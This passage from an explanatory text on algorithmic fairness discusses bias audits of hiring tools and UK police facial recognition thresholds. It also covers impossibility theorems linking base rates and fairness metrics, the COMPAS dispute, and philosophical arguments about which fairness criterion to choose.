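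The results also depended on the year, so an audit from 2017 would have misled anyone who relied on it in 2022. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%. That fall alone would have reduced the gap to a little over three points if the impact ratio had stayed the same, so women's relative position probably improved.

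Galdón-Clavell concludes that organisations should monitor their systems continuously, with outside evaluators available to help. Eticas, where Galdón-Clavell works, sells audits and could profit from this recommendation. The year-to-year changes still support repeating a test, whoever carries it out.

### Which threshold

British police search for unknown suspects by comparing a picture, such as a security camera image, with about 19 million custody photographs. They make around 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and can return only the photographs that score above a chosen threshold.

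The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, recruited 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. It used their pictures to search about 180,000 custody photographs, divided almost equally by sex and among Asian, Black and white people. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer, which the software should have found. In another 3,914 searches, it contained none, so any photograph that scored above the threshold was a false match.

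| Threshold | Correct match found, all groups | False matches, Black women | False matches, Black men | False matches, white women | False matches, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

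Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 reduces the gap in false match rates between Black and white women from 57 percentage points to 10, but it raises the ratio between those rates from about 5 to about 100. A campaigner could therefore use the table to argue that a higher threshold makes the disparity worse, while a police chief could use it to argue the opposite. The ratio of 100 is also uncertain because the test included roughly 800 searches with pictures of white women, so a rate of 0.1% represents about one false match.

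At a threshold of 0.90, Cognitec's software no longer makes false matches, but it misses more of the people it should find. It found the correct photograph in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. A report that the software "is biased" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the threshold and the type of error.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs heard about the laboratory's findings in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. Some of the lost leads would have been false matches, but the two percentages do not show how many.

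The Home Office (Britain's interior ministry) and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test gives the chance of finding the true match at the police's setting as over 99%. On the laboratory's pictures, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below. If the Home Office took its figure from this test, the police were using a setting at which at least about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database would return a false match. The Home Office says the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances", but an outsider cannot tell how limited they are without knowing the threshold.

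Who police search for also affects who comes under suspicion. A false match falls on someone whose custody photograph is in the database, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the search image. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches. When the National Physical Laboratory adjusted the mix of searches to match arrest figures, their share fell to 9%, while that of white men rose from 4% to 29%. Black women were still heavily overrepresented, since they account for only about 1% of the arrests in those figures, compared with 69% for white men.

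The laboratory tested only the software, but a trained operator and an investigating officer are supposed to check every possible match. The Home Office relies on those checks to protect people from the bias, so an evaluation of the whole process would have to measure how well they work. They may not always work well. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that an official inspection found some officers relying too heavily on the software's results.

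### New versions and other settings

A result for one version of a product may not hold for the next. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by 2025 and had reduced its error rates since the police's version, 5.5. The laboratory's figures for 5.5 therefore don't show whether the newer version is biased.

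The Home Office has chosen software from another company, Idemia, as a replacement. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it with the same volunteers and pictures. Idemia's scores use a different scale. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981, the software found every correct match and returned no false ones, so the results were identical for all groups. At a threshold of 7727, however, it found the correct photograph for 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women, a statistically significant difference. At a threshold of 2010, the rate of false matches was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those aged 42 and over.

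A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test makes a narrower claim, that there are settings at which results do not vary significantly between groups. This narrower claim is correct, but only for the kind of picture used in the test. The volunteers' faces were in focus and fully visible, whereas police often search with images from security cameras, doorbells and dashboard cameras. The laboratory warns that scores can shift with image quality and that police may have to adjust the threshold. If scores shift, a threshold of 3500 might miss people or return false matches, and might do so more often for some groups than others.

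When police scan a crowd in real time, the risk of a false match also depends on the size of the watchlist, the set of faces they are looking for, because every extra face gives the software another chance to make one. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports tests on video of volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. With 180,000 faces on the watchlist and a threshold of 50, the system raised a false alert 2.67% of the times a Black woman walked past, and raised none for white volunteers.

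Police watchlists are much smaller, so the laboratory scaled the rates down in proportion. It expected about 1 in 375 passes by Black women to trigger a false alert if the list held 18,000 faces, and 1 in 3,750 if it held 1,800. Police guidance suggests that false alerts should affect fewer than 1 person in 1,000. The laboratory therefore judged the same software at the same threshold "not equitable" with the longer list and equitable with the shorter one. Scaling leaves the ratio between the groups unchanged, so someone who cares mainly about relative risk would reject the second verdict. The measurement is also rough, because all 21 false alerts at this threshold came from ten volunteers.

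### Does splitting the data always turn up bias?

A vendor could fairly object that anyone who divides data into enough pieces will find a disparity somewhere. An evaluator who runs 1,000 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 50 false alarms even if the tool treats every group alike, and small groups make the problem worse.

However, chance is a poor explanation for the pymetrics results. The data included about as many Black applicants as Hispanic applicants, and Bommasani and colleagues tested a similar number of positions for each group. If dividing the data had created the disparities, they should have appeared at a similar rate for both groups. But after the correction, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 0.8% against Hispanic applicants.

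The objection is more serious for the Barcelona audit, which divides the same records by salary, working hours, sector, education, age and country of origin. With so many comparisons, some gaps would probably appear by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in mid-salary shortlisting, given its size and the number of candidates. But its impact ratio of 0.786 is barely below the four-fifths threshold, and slightly different salary bands might have put it above.

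An evaluator can avoid most of this trouble by dividing the decisions according to the use case. A hiring tool accepts or rejects people for a particular position, so the evaluator should calculate results for each position at the threshold the employer uses. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, the EEOC's guidelines also work job by job. Barcelona Activa controls the shortlist, so its evaluation has to include shortlisting rates, whatever employers do afterward. For the police, the evaluator should divide results by software version, type of search, threshold and database. An evaluator can make all of these choices before seeing any results, because they follow from how the organisation uses the system.

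Further splits of the decisions, such as by salary band or month, are optional. They can uncover real problems, but an evaluator should either choose them in advance or check any surprising result on new data. Within each use case, the evaluator still has to decide which protected groups and combinations of groups to compare.

When a position attracts too few applicants for a separate test, the evaluator can combine it with positions that use the same model and threshold and attract similar applicants, and explain the choice in the record. Combining positions only because their tools come from the same vendor is much harder to justify, although official guidance on New York City's hiring-tool law appears to allow it.

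## Why fairness metrics conflict

The hiring tool in the first section passes 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups, but its selection rates and predictive values differ between the groups. Outside a few special cases, better engineering cannot make the tool equal on every measure, because the groups have different base rates and the measures depend on one another. Researchers studying educational and employment tests found such conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s, and a dispute over a tool for American courts revived the subject in 2016.

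### Four criteria and the complaints behind them

As before, Y is the recorded outcome (1 for a qualified applicant) and Ŷ is the tool's decision (1 for a pass). S is the score used to make that decision. Each fairness criterion requires a particular probability to be equal in groups A and B.

- **Demographic parity:** P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B). The complaint behind it is "People in my group get through less often."
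- **Equal error rates:** P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B), and the same with Y = 0. The complaint is "The tool makes more mistakes about people like me, even when we are just as qualified."
- **Predictive parity:** P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, B). The complaint, usually from whoever acts on the decisions, is "I can't trust a pass from one group as much as a pass from the other."
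- **Calibration within groups:** P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) for every score s. The complaint is "The same score means different things for different people."

A stricter form of calibration requires the score to equal the probability of being qualified, so that in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified.

Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity, even though the two criteria look alike. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and everyone who passes scores either 0.6 or 0.9. In group A, 80 of every 100 people who pass score 0.9, so 84 of the 100 are qualified. In group B, only 20 of every 100 people who pass score 0.9, so 66 are qualified. The shares differ because the people who pass have a different mix of scores in each group, even though each score means the same thing in both.

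### How base rates tie the measures together

Chouldechova's main result is an equation that links four quantities within a single group: the base rate p, the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the positive predictive value (PPV). In a group of N people, the tool passes p × TPR × N qualified people and (1 − p) × FPR × N unqualified people. The PPV is the qualified share of everyone who passes, so for each qualified person who passes, (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people pass too. These are two ways of writing the same ratio:

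(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR**

The first factor, p/(1 − p), is the odds that a member of the group is qualified. If two groups have different odds, they cannot have the same values for all three other quantities unless one of the remaining factors is zero.

In group A, half the applicants are qualified, so the odds are 1 and the equation gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, as in the table. In group B, the odds are 3/7. To match group A's predictive value and true positive rate, both 80%, group B would need a false positive rate of 3/7 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 8.6%. The tool would still pass 240 qualified people from group B, but only 60 unqualified ones instead of 140. An unqualified applicant from group A would then be more than twice as likely to pass as one from group B.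 Group B's selection rate would also fall from 38% to 30%, reducing the impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.60.

The employer might prefer to keep the false positive rate at 20% and the predictive value at 80% for both groups. The tool would then have to pass 140 unqualified and 560 qualified applicants from group B, which has only 300 qualified applicants. The employer could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 8.6%, but with a predictive value of 80%, the tool could then pass only about 171 of group A's 500 qualified applicants.

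Equalising the selection rates creates a different problem. If the employer raises group B's rate to 50%, the tool selects 500 people from a group with 300 qualified members, so at least 200 of the 500 are unqualified. The predictive value for group B can't exceed 60%, and its false positive rate is at least 29%. If the employer lowers group A's rate to 38% instead, the tool has to reject at least 120 qualified members of group A.

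Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) show in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ, equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold if the tool has no false positives or no true positives. Many summaries list perfect prediction as the only case where this is possible. But a very strict tool might pass 40% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else. Its error rates would be equal and every pass would be correct, even though it rejected most of the qualified applicants.

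### The same conflict among scores

Many tools give a judge, doctor or recruiter a score and leave the decision to that person. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for such scores. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores meet the stricter form of calibration within each group.
2. People without the property (here, unqualified applicants) have the same average score in both groups.
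3. People with the property (qualified applicants) have the same average score in both groups.

The second and third conditions are versions of equal error rates for scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

The proof needs little more than averages. Suppose 100 members of a group score 0.7. By calibration, 70 of them are qualified, and their scores also add up to 70. The same is true at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to its number of qualified members, and its average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of the unqualified members and y the average score of the qualified ones. Then

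(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, or **x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)**

If qualified people have an average score of y and unqualified people an average of x, then x = 1 − y in group A and x = 3/7 × (1 − y) in group B. When qualified people in both groups average 0.7, unqualified people average 0.30 in group A and about 0.13 in group B. The two groups can share both averages only if 1 − y = 3/7 × (1 − y), which means y = 1 and x = 0. Since scores can't be above 1 or below 0, every qualified person must then score exactly 1 and every unqualified person exactly 0. The same argument works for any two different base rates.

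The cautious tool described above does not contradict this theorem, because calibration also applies to the people a tool rejects. In group A, 37.5% of the people it rejects are qualified, compared with about 20% in group B, so the tool is not calibrated across the two groups.

When the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions but is useless for choosing between people. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a more informative rule exists only for some datasets.

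In their medical example, more women than men carry a disease. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's risk of being a carrier must then have at least one of three faults: its estimates are too high or too low on average for at least one sex, non-carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than non-carriers of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other.

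### COMPAS

The 2016 dispute concerned COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. A positive here is a prediction that someone will reoffend, so a false positive harms the defendant. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for people in Broward County, Florida, along with records of whether they reoffended within two years.

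ProPublica treated scores above 4 as high risk. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high score. Among those who did reoffend, Black people were about half as likely as white people to have a low score. Chouldechova reanalysed the data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, and her regression results imply false positive rates of 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants.

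Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. About 59% of white defendants with high scores reoffended, as did a similar share of Black defendants with high scores. Other researchers found that the scores were also calibrated.

ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they measured different things. ProPublica measured the share of people who did not reoffend who had high scores, while Northpointe measured the share of people with high scores who reoffended. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which gives odds of about 1.04 and 0.64. Chouldechova's equation shows that, with these odds, a tool with equal predictive values and equal true positive rates would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the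 Black defendants who did reoffend.

Northpointe could not have equalised the false positive rates for Black and white defendants by recalculating the scores without making another measure worse. Chouldechova calculates that if the predictive value had stayed at 59%, equal rates would have required COMPAS to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. It missed about 47% of the white defendants who reoffended.

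Some critics objected that ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low and proposed 7, but Chouldechova found large gaps in the error rates at 7 too. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

The false positives still cause harm even if Northpointe's defence is correct. If judges give everyone with a high score the longer of two sentences, Black defendants who would not have reoffended get longer sentences on average than their white counterparts. The average difference is the gap between the two sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates, or about two and a half months if the sentences are 12 months apart. Whether that matters more than predictive parity is a question about punishment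 that mathematics cannot settle. Both sides also treated recorded reoffending as actual reoffending, which is open to challenge.

### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

Chouldechova leaves demographic parity aside because it is hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. It matters more in hiring, where the four-fifths rule is a looser form of it. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, worked out when it is compatible with equal error rates. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one selection rate from the other gives

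**gap in selection rates = (p for group A − p for group B) × (TPR − FPR)**

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the tool passes qualified and unqualified people equally often, so it is no better than a lottery. Kleinberg and colleagues had already noted the conflict between these criteria, but not the exception when TPR equals FPR.

For the hiring tool, the formula gives a gap of 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points, which is the whole difference between the pass rates of 50% and 38%. Making the tool more accurate would widen the gap. A perfect tool would pass 50% of group A and 30% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.60. With these base rates and equal error rates across groups, a tool can meet the four-fifths rule only if it passes qualified applicants at no more than three times the rate of unqualified ones. The tool in the table passes them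 at four times the rate. The employer could raise the impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.80 by switching to a less accurate tool that passes 75% of qualified applicants and 25% of unqualified ones.

Bargh and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a model to preselect mortgage applications. One-third of the 6,000 applicants who are experienced workers repay on time, compared with one-tenth of the 2,000 who are young workers. If the model accepts 70% of reliable payers and 30% of unreliable ones in each group, it preselects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young. If the model must instead preselect 30% of each group while still accepting 70% of reliable payers, it has to accept 10% of unreliable payers among the experienced workers and about 26% among the young.

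Evaluators often measure only selection rates because they have no reliable data on outcomes. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing selection rates in its guidance on risk profiling. Bargh and colleagues warn that groups can have equal selection rates but unequal error rates, or the reverse. They advise evaluators to examine the groups' base rates before interpreting the result.

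Demographic parity and predictive parity are easier to combine. A tool could pass 240 qualified and 60 unqualified people from each group of 1,000, giving both groups a selection rate of 30% and a predictive value of 80%. But it would pass 80% of the qualified people in group B and only 48% of those in group A, who could reasonably object.

Matsui Smola and Smola extend the analysis to whole scores by requiring equality at every possible threshold. With their results added, the position when base rates differ is as follows:

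| Criteria | Can both hold? |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equal error rates | Only if the tool is no better than a lottery |
| Demographic parity and predictive parity | Yes, but with unequal true positive rates |
| Equal error rates and predictive parity | Only if the tool has no false positives or no true positives |
| Demographic parity at every threshold and calibration | No |
| Equal error rates at every threshold and calibration | Only if prediction is perfect |

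### What the proofs assume

These proofs apply to any method of producing scores or decisions, whether it is a panel of human interviewers or a neural network, and whether or not it uses the protected attribute. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem holds even if the scorer knows the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of characteristics. More data or a better algorithm therefore can't remove the conflict unless it makes prediction perfect.

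The proofs assume that everyone has a definite outcome and that the groups' base rates differ. They also apply to one population at a time, so two criteria that conflict for one employer's applicants may be compatible for another's.

A calibrated score can still produce equal error rates at one particular threshold, so the results for scores are narrower than people often suppose. Suppose the hiring tool gives 0.80 to the people it passes from group A and 0.20 to those it rejects. In group B, it gives 0.63 and 0.10. Up to rounding, each score equals the share of people with that score who are qualified, so the tool is calibrated. With a pass mark of 0.5, it passes 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies to the average scores, which do differ. Qualified people average 0.68 in group A and 0.52 in group B. This difference matters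 only if the recruiter sees the scores rather than just who passed.

Under the theorems, the employer can also choose which equality to give up. Chouldechova lists three options for a tool that can't satisfy every equality at once: unequal false negative rates, unequal false positive rates or unequal predictive values. The right choice depends on how the decision affects people.

### When nearly equal is good enough

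The proofs above concern exact equality, which few evaluators demand. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score meets their three conditions to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. "Nearly" here means within √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4). For an error of 1%, this is about 0.10, so if the base rates differ by more than about 10 percentage points, people with the property must score at least 0.9 on average. For an error of 5%, it is about 0.32, so the theorem places no restriction on groups whose base rates are within 32 points of each other.

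Matsui Smola and Smola's version is more informative at moderate tolerances. For a calibrated score, the average distance between a person's score and the true outcome (0 or 1) can be no larger than the tolerance divided by the gap in base rates. Suppose the employer allows the average scores of qualified people to differ by five points (0.05) between the groups, and allows the same difference for unqualified people. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the average distance must be at most 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. Scoring everyone in group A at the base rate would give a distance of 0.5, and the calibrated tool described above has a distance of 0.32, so the employer would need a noticeably better tool, though not a perfect one.

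Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility results have made people too pessimistic. They studied decisions rather than scores, and looked for cases in which the false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values were all nearly equal. The invented applicants show that this can be done:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, passed | 260 of 500 | 171 of 300 |
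| Unqualified, passed | 65 of 500 | 57 of 700 |
| True positive rate | 52% | 57% |
| False positive rate | 13% | 8% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 75% |

No gap on Bell and colleagues' three measures exceeds five percentage points, although the base rates are 20 points apart. Those measures do not include the selection rate, so the impact ratio can still be low, and here it is only 0.70.

A computer search tested how common such cases are by going through combinations of the three measures in one-percentage-point steps, for many pairs of base rates. With exact equality and imperfect prediction, it found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. With a tolerance of ten points, it found 199,314. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart, and gaps of 10 to 15 points are common in practice. The number of combinations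 was highest when both base rates were near 50%.

Bell and colleagues then turned to five real datasets. They searched for a set of people to select such that the three measures were close across groups and 30% of the selections were mistakes. They repeated the search for different numbers of people selected. Some of the results were:

| Prediction task and groups | Base rates | Share of people selected for which the search succeeded |
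|---|---|---|
| Employment in New York, women and men | 44% and 49% | All sizes |
| Travel time in New York, four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes risk in Bangladesh, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian-language exam, women and men | 4% and 11% | None |
| German-language exam in Ukraine, rural and urban students | 27% and 9% | None |

A small gap in base rates did not guarantee that the search would succeed. It failed for the Ukrainian-language exam, where the gap was six points, but succeeded for travel time, where the gap was up to 21 points. This fits Bell and colleagues' finding that there is less room for a solution when base rates are far from 50%. Combining attributes makes the search harder, because the largest gap between groups defined by both race and sex is at least as big as the largest gap by race or sex alone.

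These results show that suitable selections exist, but not that a tool can find them. The computer used everyone's true outcome to choose whom to select, whereas a hiring tool has only the application. At the stricter threshold in the first section, the invented tool passes 60% of qualified and 10% of unqualified people in each group. Its predictive values for the two groups are then 86% and 72%, a 14-point gap that is well outside a five-point tolerance. An employer would have to test whether its own tool can do better.

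As with the police software, a small gap in percentage points can also be a large ratio. False positive rates of 1% and 6% would be within the tolerance, even though one is six times the other.

Demographic parity and equal error rates can also be approximately compatible, with some loss of accuracy. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, in each group, TPR minus FPR is at most (gap in selection rates + larger of the two gaps in error rates) / gap in base rates. If the employer allows a gap of five points in selection rates and five in error rates, the limit is (0.05 + 0.05)/0.2, or 50 points. The tool in the table achieves 60, so it would have to become worse at telling qualified from unqualified applicants.

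### Why a longer checklist doesn't certify fairness

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of fairness criteria can guarantee that a tool is fair, so an evaluator cannot establish fairness by testing more of them. They call the result the Pokémon theorem, after the game's slogan about catching them all.

In this framework, a criterion compares the average of some quantity in two groups. The quantity can be anything an evaluator can calculate from a person's data, such as whether the tool approves them. Suppose a tool gives everyone in one group a score of 0.5, and gives half of the other group 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, so the tool passes a test that compares average scores, but it fails a test that compares the shares scoring above 0.7. The evaluator can use both tests, but some other pairs of groups will have scores that pass both and still differ in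 another way.

The proof represents the difference between the two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each fairness criterion tests whether the arrow has any length in one direction. If the tool meets every criterion on a finite list, the arrow is at right angles to all the directions those criteria test. But if the groups' data differ at all, the arrow has some length, so a criterion that tests the arrow's own direction will detect a difference. Adding that criterion to the list solves the problem only for these two groups.

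Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when the base rates are equal, and it shows only that meeting some criteria can't guarantee the rest, not that any of them conflict. It covers two groups and an outcome with two values, and it excludes definitions of fairness based on comparing similar individuals or on what caused a decision. It also requires data that can take infinitely many values. If applicants could differ only in their answers to three yes-or-no questions, a short list of tests would be enough to show that the groups were identical.

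The theorem sets a very demanding standard of fairness because any difference between the groups' data violates some criterion. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application. In Adult Income, a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000, the quantity that best distinguished men from women was most closely related to hours worked. Few people would call a lending model unfair just because men and women in its data work different hours.

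In practice, a well-chosen list of criteria can still cover most of the difference between two groups. Using the mathematically best criteria, Matsui Smola and Smola needed two to account for 90% of the measured difference between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. They needed 12 for Adult Income and 30 for California census data on white and non-white residents. These criteria are abstract combinations of variables that an evaluator would struggle to explain, so they also tried comparing men's and women's averages on each variable in Adult Income. They needed 34 comparisons to reach 90% when they took the variables in column order, but only four when they started with the variable on which men and women differed most.

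## Choosing a metric and defending the choice

The theorems in the previous section show that an evaluator usually has to give up some kind of equality, but they don't show which. The evaluator has to justify that choice with an argument about what fairness requires or who gets hurt. Philosophers, statisticians and lawyers have offered several such arguments, and they disagree about how much a gap between two groups proves.

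### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) tries to rule out fairness criteria with a thought experiment. Each person in a population randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, which varies from coin to coin. Each person then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

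Hedden's argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can break a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
2. This algorithm is perfectly fair. It ignores which room people are in and uses only the relevant fact about them, and no other method would predict better.
3. It can break every common criterion except calibration within groups.

The third premise is a matter of arithmetic. Hedden puts 20 people in each room. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict, the results are as follows:

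| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People who get heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The conflicts between criteria in the previous section arose mostly from different base rates. Here the base rates are equal, and the gaps appear because room A's coins are easier to predict. Hedden tests 11 criteria, and the algorithm violates 10 of them.

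In a reply summarised in *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023), Hertweck and three colleagues accept the argument but deny that it covers most machine learning. A coin's label describes that coin alone, and anyone could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. A model that scores a job applicant relies on how similar people turned out. Equal error rates might still be necessary for that kind of prediction to be fair.

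Hedden has a partial answer. He asks readers to imagine any well-calibrated method of predicting loan default, using any features, and then to assign the borrowers to the two rooms at random. The predictions can again violate the criteria, though nobody fares worse because of their room. The source of the data therefore seems to matter less than the random assignment. The rooms have not shaped anyone's life, whereas race and sex affect schooling, work and contact with the police. Hedden concedes this difference and accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. He denies only that they amount to unfairness by themselves.

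Hedden keeps calibration as a fairness criterion because a score that means different things in different groups seems to treat people differently for belonging to them. Scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women in Broward County with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. A judge who treated every 7 alike would be too harsh on women. Some philosophers reject calibration as well. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't regard ordinary hiring as unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and that algorithms should not face a different standard.

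Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a lender can also use a calibrated score to discriminate deliberately. Suppose half the applicants in a postcode have a 5% chance of default and the other half a 35% chance. A bank that looks only at postcodes gives them all a score of 20%, which is calibrated if Black and white residents default equally often. With a cut-off of 15%, the bank rejects everyone there, including the safe half. If most Black applicants live in such postcodes, the bank can turn nearly all of them away. An evaluator who relies on calibration therefore has to check what available information the score leaves out.

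### One cut-off, unequal errors

Corbett-Davies and Goel's case against equal error rates starts from a theory of good decisions. Suppose a judge is deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. Detention does harm c. If released, the defendant has probability r of committing a crime that does harm b. Detention is worthwhile if r × b is at least c, so the judge should detain defendants whose risk, r, is at least c/b. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime has a threshold of 25%.

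If these costs are the same for everyone, Corbett-Davies and Goel argue, judges should apply the same threshold to everyone, using the best available estimates of risk. Error rates will then differ whenever risk is spread differently within the groups. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people in one group have a 40% risk of offending and the rest have a 10% risk. Judges detain the 400, of whom 240 would not have offended. In the whole group, 780 people would not have offended, so the false positive rate is 240 out of 780, or 31%. If only 200 of 1,000 people in another group have the 40% risk, the same calculation gives 14%, even though judges applied the same threshold to both groups. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because error rates reflect people far from the threshold as well as those at the margin.

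In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Starting from a common detention threshold of 25%, Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that the least harmful way to equalise the false positive rates is to use thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their text swaps the two figures, which must be a slip, since they then call the standard for white defendants too strict.) Judges would then detain white defendants whose risk is too low to justify detention and release some Black defendants whose risk is high enough. The victims of any resulting crimes would often be Black too.

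Better information about Black defendants would not necessarily close the gap in false positive rates. A randomly chosen reoffender outscored a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants, so the predictions were about equally good for both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalise the false positive rates at a single threshold only by making the scores for Black defendants worse. They merged high-risk and low-risk people and gave them all the average score, until the 76% had fallen to 57%. Guessing would give 50%.

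A false positive rate can improve while a group's position worsens. Suppose judges detain 200 of the 1,000 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a rate of 20%. Police begin arresting people for minor drug offences, which brings 600 more low-risk Black defendants before the courts. Judges release all of them, and none reoffends. The false positive rate drops to 12.5% (200 of 1,600), although 600 more people now have an arrest on their record.

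The argument for a single threshold depends heavily on its assumptions. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining a Black defendant may do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify different thresholds. Their argument also requires accurate estimates of risk, which arrest records may not provide. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects more broadly that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and prefers to measure how automated decisions affect people's welfare. Even someone who accepts the single threshold can't tell from a false positive rate alone whether it was applied, because a high rate can mean that a group contains more high-risk people or that somebody applied a lower threshold to it.

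### Unequal errors as a warning

The law professor Deborah Hellman treats that ambiguity as a reason to investigate. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) starts from the idea that a legal standard reflects how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another. William Blackstone, for example, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If courts followed Blackstone for white defendants but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, people would call it discrimination. Hellman argues that a tool appears to do something similar when most of its mistakes about one group are false positives and most of its mistakes about another are false negatives.

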